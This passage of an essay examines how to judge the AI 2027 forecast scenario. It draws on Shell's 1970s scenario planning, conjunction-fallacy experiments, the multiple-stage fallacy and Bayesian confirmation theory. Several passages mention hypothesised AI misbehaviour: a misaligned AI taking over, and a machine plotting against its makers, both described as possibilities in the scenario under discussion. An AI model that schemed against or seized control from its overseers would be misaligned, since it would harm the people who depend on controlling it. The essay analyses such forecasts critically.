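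His point about checkable answers has held up longer. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing". But he noted that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Biology and business have no equivalent. He compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not generalise to much else. It is still unknown whether this result will generalise, and success in mathematics alone can't settle the question.

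### Where rivals expected less

The arguments from Newman and the LessWrong commenters apply only to rivals who also expected the early events, and many forecasters did not. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with proven records of good prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. That result should raise the odds of any worldview that implied a 23% chance tenfold relative to theirs. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had expected much slower progress over the 18 months to October 2026 than occurred. AI experts did better but also expected too little progress, while AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

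Skeptics of *AI 2027* also made forecasts with deadlines. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a LessWrong post, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not substantially speed up software projects and would produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident. One of the scenario's authors agreed, for the median case, with the prediction about breakthroughs. The Riemann proof came more than a year before the deadline, so both forecasts were too pessimistic about breakthroughs if a proof found with human guidance counts.

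Narayanan and Kapoor face a similar difficulty. In Asterisk, both camps agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026, OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results from an internal model. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system might be a real step towards AGI or might have no use outside mathematics. If mathematics counts as science, the shared forecast looks to have failed more than two years early. The camp behind the scenario had "only barely" accepted the slow outlook that included this forecast, because they considered strong AGI in 2027 plausible. The failure counts against both camps, but it should count more against Narayanan and Kapoor, who did not expect strong AGI any time soon.

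## The case for treating scenarios as preparation, and the record of scenario planning

Kokotajlo, Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect events to show whose view of AI is right. Many professional scenario planners think this is the wrong way to judge a scenario. They write for companies and governments that must make decisions now about things like refineries, which last for decades, without knowing what the world will be like. Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, who worked as planners at the oil company Shell, wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's kind of planning "has never really been about predicting the future". In a video for Shell, the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt says that scenarios are about how people make decisions now, and that thinking they are about the future is perhaps the worst temptation in the field.

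On this view, a scenario that never comes true may still have helped people prepare, just as a school that holds a fire drill hasn't made a bad forecast if no fire breaks out.

### From nuclear war to the oil business

Scenario planning comes from American military planning after the Second World War. Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation strategist who became notorious for arguing that countries could survive a nuclear war, left RAND in 1961 and formed the Hudson Institute, a think tank. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes how Kahn's staff listed political, military and other factors that might shape the world, then varied and combined them to produce "alternative future worlds". Kahn generally opposed extending current trends, because the changes he wanted to study were often abrupt and involved several forces at once.

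In 1967, Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which described a "standard world" that continued trends already decades old, and a set of variations on it. The book became an unexpected bestseller, and large companies began paying to attend Kahn's seminars. That same year, two Shell planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in a scenario exercise at Hudson. According to the historian Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), the exercise produced essentially two worlds, one of free trade and growth and the other of protectionism and government control.

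Shell then relied on a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed the future would be more of the same. Its planners had also tried probabilities. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) describes a Shell study from January 1971, "A Probabilistic Approach", that apparently made no allowance for oil costing more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, recalls that the price by then was several times higher than that.

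### How Wack's team built its scenarios

Wack explained the method in *Scenarios* (1985), the first of two articles for *Harvard Business Review*. The early attempts failed. At Shell's French company, Wack combined two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would liberalise its oil market or leave it alone. The four resulting scenarios didn't help anyone decide what to do, because managers already knew that gas might be plentiful or scarce.

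When Wack studied the uncertainties more closely, however, he found that some were not really uncertain. He called these *predetermined elements*, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the river will flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days after that. The uncertainties that remain and matter to the decision are *critical uncertainties*, and scenarios should differ mainly on these.

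Wack's team applied the idea to oil in three steps:

1. They estimated demand. Imports were growing faster every year, and soon the world would have almost no spare production capacity.
2. They asked what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so it would do better by raising prices than by pumping more. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend all the money it would earn by selling it as fast as buyers wished.
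3. They compared the countries. None had both ample reserves and ample ability to spend the revenue, so none had a strong reason to supply all the extra oil.

The team concluded that a disruption was coming, but did not know when it would come, how far prices would rise or how governments would react. In September 1972, it presented six scenarios, grouped into two families, to Shell's top managers.

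| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Supply is disrupted around 1975, and private companies deal with it |
| A2 | Supply is disrupted around 1975, and governments take control |
| A3 | Supply is disrupted around 1975, nobody finds a solution, and an energy crisis follows |
| B1 | About ten years of low economic growth keep demand within supply |
| B2 | Producers and consumers cooperate, and the world muddles through |
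| B3 | Oil stays plentiful, thanks to three "miracles" |

The B scenarios were meant to undermine the managers' existing beliefs. Most managers expected to go on exploring, building refineries and ordering tankers. B3 listed what would have to be true for that to make sense: companies would have to find enormous new reserves in several regions at once, producers would have to pump oil at whatever rate consumers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply. Once managers saw the list, they found it much harder to believe in business as usual.

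Wack thought that six scenarios were far too many and regretted not giving them proper names. But he didn't think a single best forecast was the remedy. Forecasts usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they work for years and then fail when a major change makes them most necessary. Planners usually withhold probabilities for the same reason. A manager who hears that one scenario has a 60% chance may plan only for that one, and the number may have no better basis than the study that stopped at $2.75.

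### What Shell foresaw and what it did

In October 1973, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and oil prices soon quadrupled. Wack's team had expected a disruption, though about two years later, and had explained why the market would be unable to absorb one.

Shell's scenarios did worse on price. Jefferson reports that the highest price in the January 1973 set was $6.15 a barrel, in the scenario called "Energy Crisis". Before joining Shell, he had privately told the chairman of its British parent to expect $10 to $12, and he remembers the actual rise being in line with that. If his recollection is right, one economist's forecast was closer than any of the scenarios.

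Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, notes that several other companies were also warning governments about shortages, and Andersson mentions a BP study that predicted OPEC, the exporters' cartel, would restrict supply. The embargo is therefore weaker evidence for Shell's method than it would be if only Shell had expected something like it.

Wack admits that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. His team then wrote a sharper set for 1973, which treated the disruption as certain. In it, they told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners that they were about to become a low-growth industry. Wack writes that if any managers still had doubts, the events of October "soon made them believers". Those managers found the scenarios credible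 because part of them came true, although planners say that scenarios shouldn't be judged that way.

In a history of its own scenarios, Shell (2013) credits the 1973 set with billions of dollars in gains from refineries and other installations that the company sold or decided not to replace. How much of that gain came from the scenarios depends on what Shell would have done without them. Jefferson also connects the early scenarios to an expensive mistake. The 1971 work suggested that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had designed a new kind of reactor. By 1981, Shell had concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought back Shell's share.

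Much of the story of Shell's success with scenarios comes from people with a stake in it. Fosbrook found that Shell insiders' first published accounts, in 1979 and 1980, described scenarios as a fairly ordinary business tool and didn't mention Wack. The legend of a mystic who taught Shell to see the future dates from 1989, when the journalist Art Kleiner profiled Wack for a publisher that wanted stories about business visionaries. Napier Collyns, a member of Wack's team who was by then doing public relations for Shell, had suggested the subject. Kleiner later ghostwrote books by two other Shell planners, and Collyns helped found a consultancy that sold scenarios to large companies. Fosbrook questions any direct link between the scenarios and Shell's profits. Even Kleiner, in a 2003 article on Wack for strategy+business, conceded that most companies struggle to base real decisions on the stories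 they imagine.

Turnbull agrees that Wack's admirers exaggerated the story, but argues from Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence Shell. Its leaders decided to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries, and its planners were visiting them in October 1973, the month the embargo began. Wack's papers are better evidence than memoirs written afterward, though they support the claim that the scenarios influenced Shell, not that Shell profited from them.

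They also show that Shell wanted to persuade people. Its planners urged governments to encourage energy saving, partly to weaken the case for nationalising oil. Turnbull concludes that Shell was trying less to predict the future than to "curate" it. Whoever chooses the scenarios also chooses what the audience prepares for, and can do so in their own interests.

Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, judge that Shell's later scenarios were perhaps less farsighted than its first ones but had a far deeper impact, because senior leaders took more ownership of them. Whether the later scenarios were better may therefore depend on whether their purpose was to change decisions or to anticipate events.

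### What experiments have measured

Researchers can test how scenarios affect people's judgment, though they can't test how Shell would have done without them in the 1970s. In 1993, the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker reported four experiments. Two examined whether scenarios change people's confidence ranges. A 90% confidence range for the price of oil in five years, for example, is a range that a person is 90% sure will contain the real price. The other two experiments examined whether people's beliefs were consistent with one another.

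Widening ranges improves forecasts only for people whose ranges were too narrow. If Anna gives a hundred ranges, each of which she is 90% sure contains the true answer, and only fifty do, she is overconfident, and scenarios that make her widen her ranges will help. If ninety do, wider ranges just make her forecasts less informative. A change in width therefore doesn't show that someone has become a better forecaster.

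Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work by using one bias to counter another. People tend to be overconfident about the future they expect, and a detailed story can make an unlikely future feel more probable than it is. Stories about several neglected futures might therefore reduce that overconfidence.

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran three field experiments with practising experts. The earlier experiments they found had used students. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) describes the procedure for transport infrastructure, which used four scenarios that the participating companies and agencies intended to use in their own planning. Two to six days before a workshop, and before seeing any scenario, each expert judged whether to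 invest in particular pieces of infrastructure, so the researchers could see how working with the scenarios changed those judgments.

Phadnis and colleagues found that experts became more favourable to an investment when it proved useful in the scenario they were considering, and less favourable when it didn't. Using several scenarios did not raise or lower their confidence overall. Changing one's view after each scenario is reasonable for someone who goes on to consider others, but a person who reads only one may come to favour whatever would be useful in it, however unlikely that scenario is.

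Another experiment, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business simulation in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Those who imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one, although the effect depended on their earlier performance. The game was designed to reward switching, and the same openness to change might have cost players money in a market where the old strategy still worked.

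These experiments measured confidence, consistency, investment judgments and willingness to change course, but not whether people who use scenarios predict real events more accurately. They therefore give no reason to trust a scenario's predictions, though scenario planners can fairly reply that accuracy was never their aim.

### Whether planners can do without probabilities

No organisation can prepare for every future, and it is hard to see how one could choose which to prepare for without judging which are likely. Wack's team made such judgments. Wack called the A family of scenarios the most likely outcome, and said of the disruption in the 1973 scenarios that "we knew it would happen".

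Shell even used explicit numbers when dismissing scenario B3. Its exploration staff gave each oil region a 30% chance of holding the reserves that the scenario required, but thought it very unlikely that all of them would. If there were three regions with independent chances, for instance, the probability would be 0.3³, or under 3%. Marcus multiplied probabilities in the same way to argue against *AI 2027*.

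Planners reply that they need only ask whether a future is plausible. According to Ivey Publishing, which distributes teaching material for business schools, planners using the approach taught at Oxford accept that part of the future is unpredictable and explore where the uncertainty comes from, without assigning percentages. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of the field's techniques, also advises preparing for several plausible futures and not just the expected one. In *Scenarios, Strategy, and the Strategy Process*, Kees van der Heijden, another former Shell planner, asks what the organisation would do if a given future happened, instead of what will happen.

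A planner can then look for decisions that turn out tolerably in every scenario. In 1973, Wack's team added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption arrived five or fifteen years late. The team didn't believe in either one, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared for a shock that hadn't yet come.

This reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't remove it. Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if some event occurs. If the probability of the event is p, the precaution is worth taking on average when:

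p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

If a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 10 / 200, or 5%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%, so both should take a precaution against it that has a 5% threshold, without first settling their disagreement. They would disagree about a precaution with a 40% threshold. Somebody who gives the explosion a 1% chance should reject both precautions.

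Planners are therefore right that many decisions don't require a precise forecast. But someone still has to judge whether a scenario is probable enough to justify a precaution, and "plausible" is too vague to settle that when the precaution is expensive. An early prediction that comes true matters to such a decision only if it moves someone's probability across the threshold for acting.

### Whether *AI 2027* can use this defence

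*AI 2027* shares some aims with scenario planning. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the US military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan. They also planned to award prizes for the best alternative scenarios, which could have supplied some of the futures their own story leaves out.

But they state that "our goal is predictive accuracy", and they hope their concrete predictions will let people work out years later who was right. Having invited that test, they can't dismiss a bad result by saying the scenario was only meant as preparation. They haven't tried to, since their own team graded its predictions for 2025.

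The story also covers a narrower range of futures than a scenario planner's set would. Its two endings diverge only at the committee's vote, and in both, AI progress neither stalls nor takes the decades to spread through institutions that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A government that tested a policy against both endings would learn how it might fare in a fast intelligence explosion under reckless or more cautious leaders, but not what the policy's downsides would be if no explosion came.

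Shell's 1973 scenarios, like *AI 2027*, treated a single great disruption as settled and mainly varied the response to it. Wack's team could defend this by pointing to demand, reserves and national budgets that anyone could already examine. Some of *AI 2027* rests on comparable facts, such as data centres already under construction, which are predetermined elements in Wack's sense. The feedback loop that turns AI research into superintelligence is not predetermined, because nobody has seen it run from start to finish. A scenario planner would treat it as a critical uncertainty and include at least one scenario in which it fails.

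A reader can partly correct for this by using Wack's phantoms, imagining that the intelligence explosion arrives five or fifteen years late and asking which precautions would still have been worthwhile. Used this way, *AI 2027* could be valuable even if most of its dates are wrong.

But if a scenario's misses don't count against it because it was never meant as a prediction, its hits can't count in its favour either. Someone who reads *AI 2027* only to prepare for a crisis has the same reason to read it whether or not coding agents arrived on schedule. A reader who thinks the crisis more likely because the agents arrived is using the scenario as a forecast, and should count its misses as well as its hits.

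## What added detail does to probability and to judgment

If *AI 2027* is treated as a forecast, every extra event gives the full story another way to be wrong. Yet experiments since the 1970s have found that extra events can make a story seem more likely.

### The conjunction rule

Ben, the neighbour from earlier, predicted that the couple next door would sell their house and move to Portugal. That can't be more likely than the couple selling, because every future in which they sell and move to Portugal is also a future in which they sell. This is the conjunction rule. For any events A and B:

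P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A happens either with B or without it, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). The last term can't be negative, so P(A and B) can't exceed P(A).

The rule holds even when one event causes the other. If selling made the move to Portugal certain, the two together would be as likely as the sale alone. Adding a step to a scenario therefore can't raise its probability.

### Linda, and a Soviet invasion of Poland

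People often break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with an imaginary woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People ranked eight statements about her by probability. One described her as a bank teller, and another as a bank teller who is also an active feminist.

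Of 88 undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89% ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", as did 85% of 32 doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought people were judging how well each statement fitted Linda, and feminism improves the fit. When they described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

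A causal link between two events can have the same effect. In another problem, 58% of 115 students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% of a new group made the equivalent mistake. Scenario writers try to link their events causally in this way.

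Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break, more than three times as high. (These are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.)

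The researchers suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely both are. The higher number then raises their estimate for the pair. Readers of a scenario make the same mistake if they judge each chapter only by whether it follows from the one before.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. The invasion may have made a break seem too likely. Or the forecasters who saw only the break may have given it too little probability because they didn't think of an invasion that could cause it. In that case the story drew attention to a real possibility, which is what Kokotajlo hopes scenarios will do. But someone who learns this from the story should also raise their probability for a break from any cause, since it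 can't be lower than the probability of an invasion followed by a break.

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but thought them highly misleading when used as the main way to assign probabilities. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone, applied the forecaster study to futurism by asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction.

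### What imagining an outcome does to belief in it

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than the others did. In the second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Carroll thought that imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily, and that people take this ease as a sign that the event is likely.

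*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), by the psychologist Derek Koehler, reviews many experiments of this type. People who explained or imagined a possibility became more confident that it was true. Koehler argued that the task makes people temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence, so they neglect the alternatives.

Kokotajlo writes scenarios in much the same way, assuming that each chapter has happened before he starts the next. If Koehler is right, this method could make authors overconfident as well as readers, because authors spend far longer imagining the story. Other things influence authors too, since Kokotajlo's forecast moved later while he was working on *AI 2027*.

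Repetition can also make an imagined event seem more plausible. In *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013), 30 students imagined encounters with people they knew and rated the plausibility of each on a five-point scale. Unpleasant encounters averaged 2.27 when imagined once that day and 2.77 when imagined four times. Pleasant encounters rose from 2.47 to 2.81, while neutral ones showed no reliable change. The result is only weak evidence about readers of *AI 2027*, because a story about human extinction is emotional too, but the students imagined small scenes from their own lives.

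Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture, as Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012) report in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. This might make *AI 2027* seem more likely than the account by Narayanan and Kapoor, regardless of the evidence, because a machine that plots against its makers is easier to picture than decades of slow and uneven adoption by hospitals, courts and insurance companies.

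### The dispute about wording

Some psychologists think people's answers to the Linda problem have more to do with language than with bad reasoning. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, pointed out that in everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible or believable. Listeners also expect what they are told to be relevant, and Linda's history would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 broke the conjunction rule. The students then paraphrased "probability", and only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical.

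The researchers then asked a different group how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of the 20 students broke the rule. In an earlier study by Tversky and Kahneman, 65% of students made the mistake in a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. Tversky and Kahneman thought counting people helps us see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the main reason was that a question about frequency has fewer possible meanings.

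Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman then agreed to test their disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as referee. In Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, each participant saw only one of the competing descriptions and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. Hertwig suspected that some people took "bank tellers and feminists" to include everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does in a sentence about party guests. The phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" rules out that reading, so he expected it to remove the effect, while Kahneman expected the effect to remain.

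Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people. The table gives their average estimates out of 100.

| Test | Bank tellers | Both, joined by "and" | Both, joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, with one unrelated group also to estimate | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
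| 2001, with no other group | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 2001, with five other groups to rank and estimate | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021, with no other group | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

In 2001, Hertwig's phrase removed the effect only when people had no other group to compare. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one of the causes, and Kahneman conceded that people can overcome the intuition under some conditions. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues found that the phrase made no difference. But the effect did not appear for a second character, James, a rebellious dropout from a family of artists; people estimated slightly fewer "Republicans and artists" than Republicans.

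So people do make this mistake, but whether they make it depends on how the case is described and how the question is asked. The original experiments can't show how common it is in ordinary life, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce it. Ambiguous language explains the Istanbul result less well than the Linda rankings, because the forecasters answered on a percentage scale.

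The evidence for this effect is strongest when people judge a detailed description without comparing it with a simpler one, which is how most people read a scenario. Readers can guard against the effect by imagining 100 possible futures, then asking how many include an AI takeover and how many include one that happens through the particular sequence of events in *AI 2027*. None of these experiments used anything as long or as closely argued as *AI 2027*, so nobody knows how much its detail sways its readers.

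### A story with ten steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the steps before it have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step convincing should still put the odds against the whole scenario at more than eight to one.

If the first four steps happen, six remain, and the chance of the whole story rises to 0.8⁶, or about 26%. That is more than double the original chance, but only because four steps that could have failed didn't. Each remaining step still has an 80% chance if the ones before it happen. Whether the early hits should also raise that 80% depends on what the steps have in common.

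If each of the ten steps has a 90% chance of coming true, the whole story has a 35% chance. The chance of failing is 10% at the first step, 9% at the second, and smaller at each step after that. The full story is more than three times as likely as a failure at any particular step, but it still has a 65% chance of failing somewhere.

Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make this kind of failure easy to overlook, because they make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. An intelligence explosion might stall because of a chip shortage, a war, a new law or a technical obstacle. Each cause could seem too unlikely to deserve its own scenario, even if a stall from some cause is quite likely.

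### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplication can also make an outcome look far too unlikely if someone slightly underestimates the probability of each step, and the error grows with the number of steps. Changing each step from 80% to 90% more than tripled the probability of the ten-step story. With twenty steps, the same change would raise it about tenfold.

Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example was Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. By his account, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, by Silver's numbers he had a 25% chance of getting through the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

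A forecaster estimating the probability of a later stage should assume that all the earlier ones have happened. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages as they looked in August, without imagining how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to reach them. He thinks even people who know they should assume the earlier stages tend to adjust too little, because an imagined surprise is less striking than a real one.

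The error can be very large when the stages are closely connected. Suppose Anna thinks each of three events next door has a 10% chance of happening this year: a "sold" sign, a removal van and new neighbours. If she multiplies the chances as though the events were unrelated, she gets 0.1%. But the van and the new neighbours almost always follow the sign, so the chance of all three is close to 10%. Marcus's argument about eight longshots has the same weakness.

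Yudkowsky also said that people often treat a stage as necessary when there are ways around it, and that they prefer middling probabilities because a figure like 95% sounds overconfident. He added that a motivated skeptic can exploit this preference by adding stages. The wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that multi-stage arguments may be more persuasive to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy. A LessWrong post, *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), uses AI takeover as its example and argues that the method systematically gives answers that are too low.

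Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, disputed this. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work "ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities did assume that the earlier stages had gone well, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of how the method had performed before anyone called it a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

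Kaufman is right that if every probability properly assumes the earlier stages, their product is correct however many there are. How often people get those probabilities wrong is less clear. Yudkowsky offered one election and one disputed estimate, and he granted that a low initial probability for Trump might not have been crazy. But another commenter pointed out how hard it was for Kaufman to estimate the later stages. By his numbers, there was only about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did, cryonics might have become a large and successful industry, and someone would then be more likely to develop the technology for revival.

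### The exact story and its ending

Someone who multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's steps also has to decide whether they want the probability of the exact story or of its ending by any route. If the committee in the race ending of *AI 2027* voted seven to three instead of six to four, the exact story would be false, but its ending could be the same. The story also includes China's theft of Agent-2, but a misaligned AI could take over without it.

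In the ten-step example, suppose the ending needs only five of the steps, those five are enough to produce it, and each still has an 80% chance. The ending then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while the exact story has 11%. A critic who multiplies all ten steps to get the ending's probability underestimates it by a factor of three.

Correct early predictions can also affect the probability of the exact story and the probability of its ending very differently. Suppose the exact story has an 11% chance and other routes to the ending add 14%, for a total of 25%. Then the first four steps come true, which had a chance of 0.8⁴, or 41%.

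If every other route to the ending required one of those four steps to fail, then once all four have come true, the exact story is the only route left. Its chance rises from 11% to 26%, but the ending's chance rises only from 25% to 26%. If every other route also needed the same four steps, the ending's chance rises to 0.25 / 0.41, or about 61%.

How strongly a correct early prediction supports the ending of *AI 2027* depends partly on whether other routes to that ending need the same step. Most routes to an intelligence explosion probably need AI agents that write code well, so the arrival of those agents supports many scenarios besides this one. Hardly any route needs those agents to score exactly 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, so matching that detail would probably add less support for the ending.

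## When confirmation of early steps carries over to later ones

When a scenario's early steps come true, the whole scenario becomes more probable, even if the early steps have nothing to do with the later ones, as with Marcus's eight independent longshots. So *AI 2027* as a whole can become more likely without its last chapter becoming more likely.

### The problem of irrelevant conjunction

Anna gave her neighbours a 10% chance of selling their house, then raised it to 25% when she saw the painter's van. Suppose Ben predicts that the couple will sell *and* that it will rain on Christmas Day. Anna thinks rain has a 50% chance whatever the neighbours do. Seeing the van therefore raised her estimate that both will happen from 5% to 12.5%, a two-and-a-half-fold increase, even though the van has no bearing on the weather.

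Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. They usually define support as an increase in probability, so the van counts as support for a claim that is partly about rain. *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox* (2013) gives a stranger example, in which astronomical data that support Einstein's figure for how far the sun bends light also support the combination of that figure with the claim that water released from the Fukushima nuclear plant is acceptably safe.

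Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, defined the problem precisely. An added claim X is irrelevant to a hypothesis H if adding it makes no difference to how strongly one should expect the evidence E:

P(E | H and X) = P(E | H)

They proved that, in that case, any evidence that raises the probability of H also raises the probability of "H and X". But on two of the three most common measures of support, "H and X" gains less support than H does, as Anna's numbers show.

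| Measure of support | Sale | Sale and rain |
|---|---|---|
| New probability minus old | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 2.7 |
| New probability divided by old | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The last measure gives both claims the same support, but Pitts (2011) points out in *Irrelevant Conjunction and the Ratio Measure or Historical Skepticism* that the irrelevant claim itself gets none. The chance of rain on Christmas Day was 50% before the van came and is still 50%.

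Maher (2004) replied in *Bayesianism and Irrelevant Conjunction* that there was no problem to solve, because the intuition behind it is false. Before someone tosses a fair coin twice, the chance of two heads is 1/4. If the first toss lands heads, the chance of two heads rises to 1/2, but the chance that the second toss lands heads is still 1/2. Maher's reply is convincing for anyone who takes "supports" to mean only "makes more probable". But a reader who hears that a combination has gained support may wrongly assume that every part of it has.

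Suppose the early half of a scenario has a 20% chance of coming true and is unrelated to the late half. If it comes true, the author can truthfully say that the whole scenario is now five times as likely as it was at publication, but the late half is no more likely than before.

### How support passes through a worldview

On Kokotajlo and Lifland's account, the early predictions in *AI 2027* that come true support a worldview, and that worldview makes the later steps more likely. But one claim can support a second, and the second a third, without the first supporting the third. Roche and Shogenji, in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, give the example of a woman who is an academic philosopher. Her job makes it more likely that she has a doctorate, and a doctorate makes it more likely that a person is well paid, but her job does not make it more likely that she is well paid.

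The chain fails because her job is evidence about her pay apart from what it suggests about her doctorate. Support is certain to carry over if the middle claim *screens off* the evidence from the final claim, meaning that once someone knows whether the middle claim is true, the evidence doesn't change the probability of the final one. For instance, if Anna already knew whether the couple were selling, the painters would probably give her no further evidence about whether the couple were moving to Portugal.

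Even then, Roche and Shogenji prove in *Dwindling Confirmation* that under screening off, evidence supports the final claim less than the middle one, as long as no claim in the chain logically guarantees its neighbour. This holds on all thirteen measures of support they list. Suppose Anna thinks the couple have a 30% chance of moving to Portugal if they sell and a 1% chance if they don't. The van raises the probability of Portugal from about 4% to about 8%. The likelihood ratio is 3 for the sale but 2.2 for Portugal.

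A worldview also has parts, and early hits may not support all of them. In *Inferential Rules for Confirmatory Robustness*, Lehtinen discusses a 1991 proposal by the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin that evidence for one consequence of a theory can support the theory, and through it a different consequence. Without some restriction, this would allow evidence to support anything. Someone could add to the theory the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, and the evidence would then support that too. Building on earlier work by other philosophers, Lehtinen lets support pass only through the parts of the theory needed to derive the evidence.

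The worldview behind *AI 2027* includes the claim that companies can produce capable agents by spending much more on computing power and training. It also includes the claim that once such agents do AI research, progress will feed on itself fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The arrival of good coding agents by 2026 depends on the first claim but not the second, so it directly supports only the first. This is one way to put Newman's point that rival views predicted much the same events.

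The claim about feedback, unlike the one about green cheese, depends on an earlier step. An explosion requires agents that can do research, so evidence that companies can build them removes one way the explosion could have failed to happen. How much this matters depends on how likely a reader thought that failure was.

### A worked example

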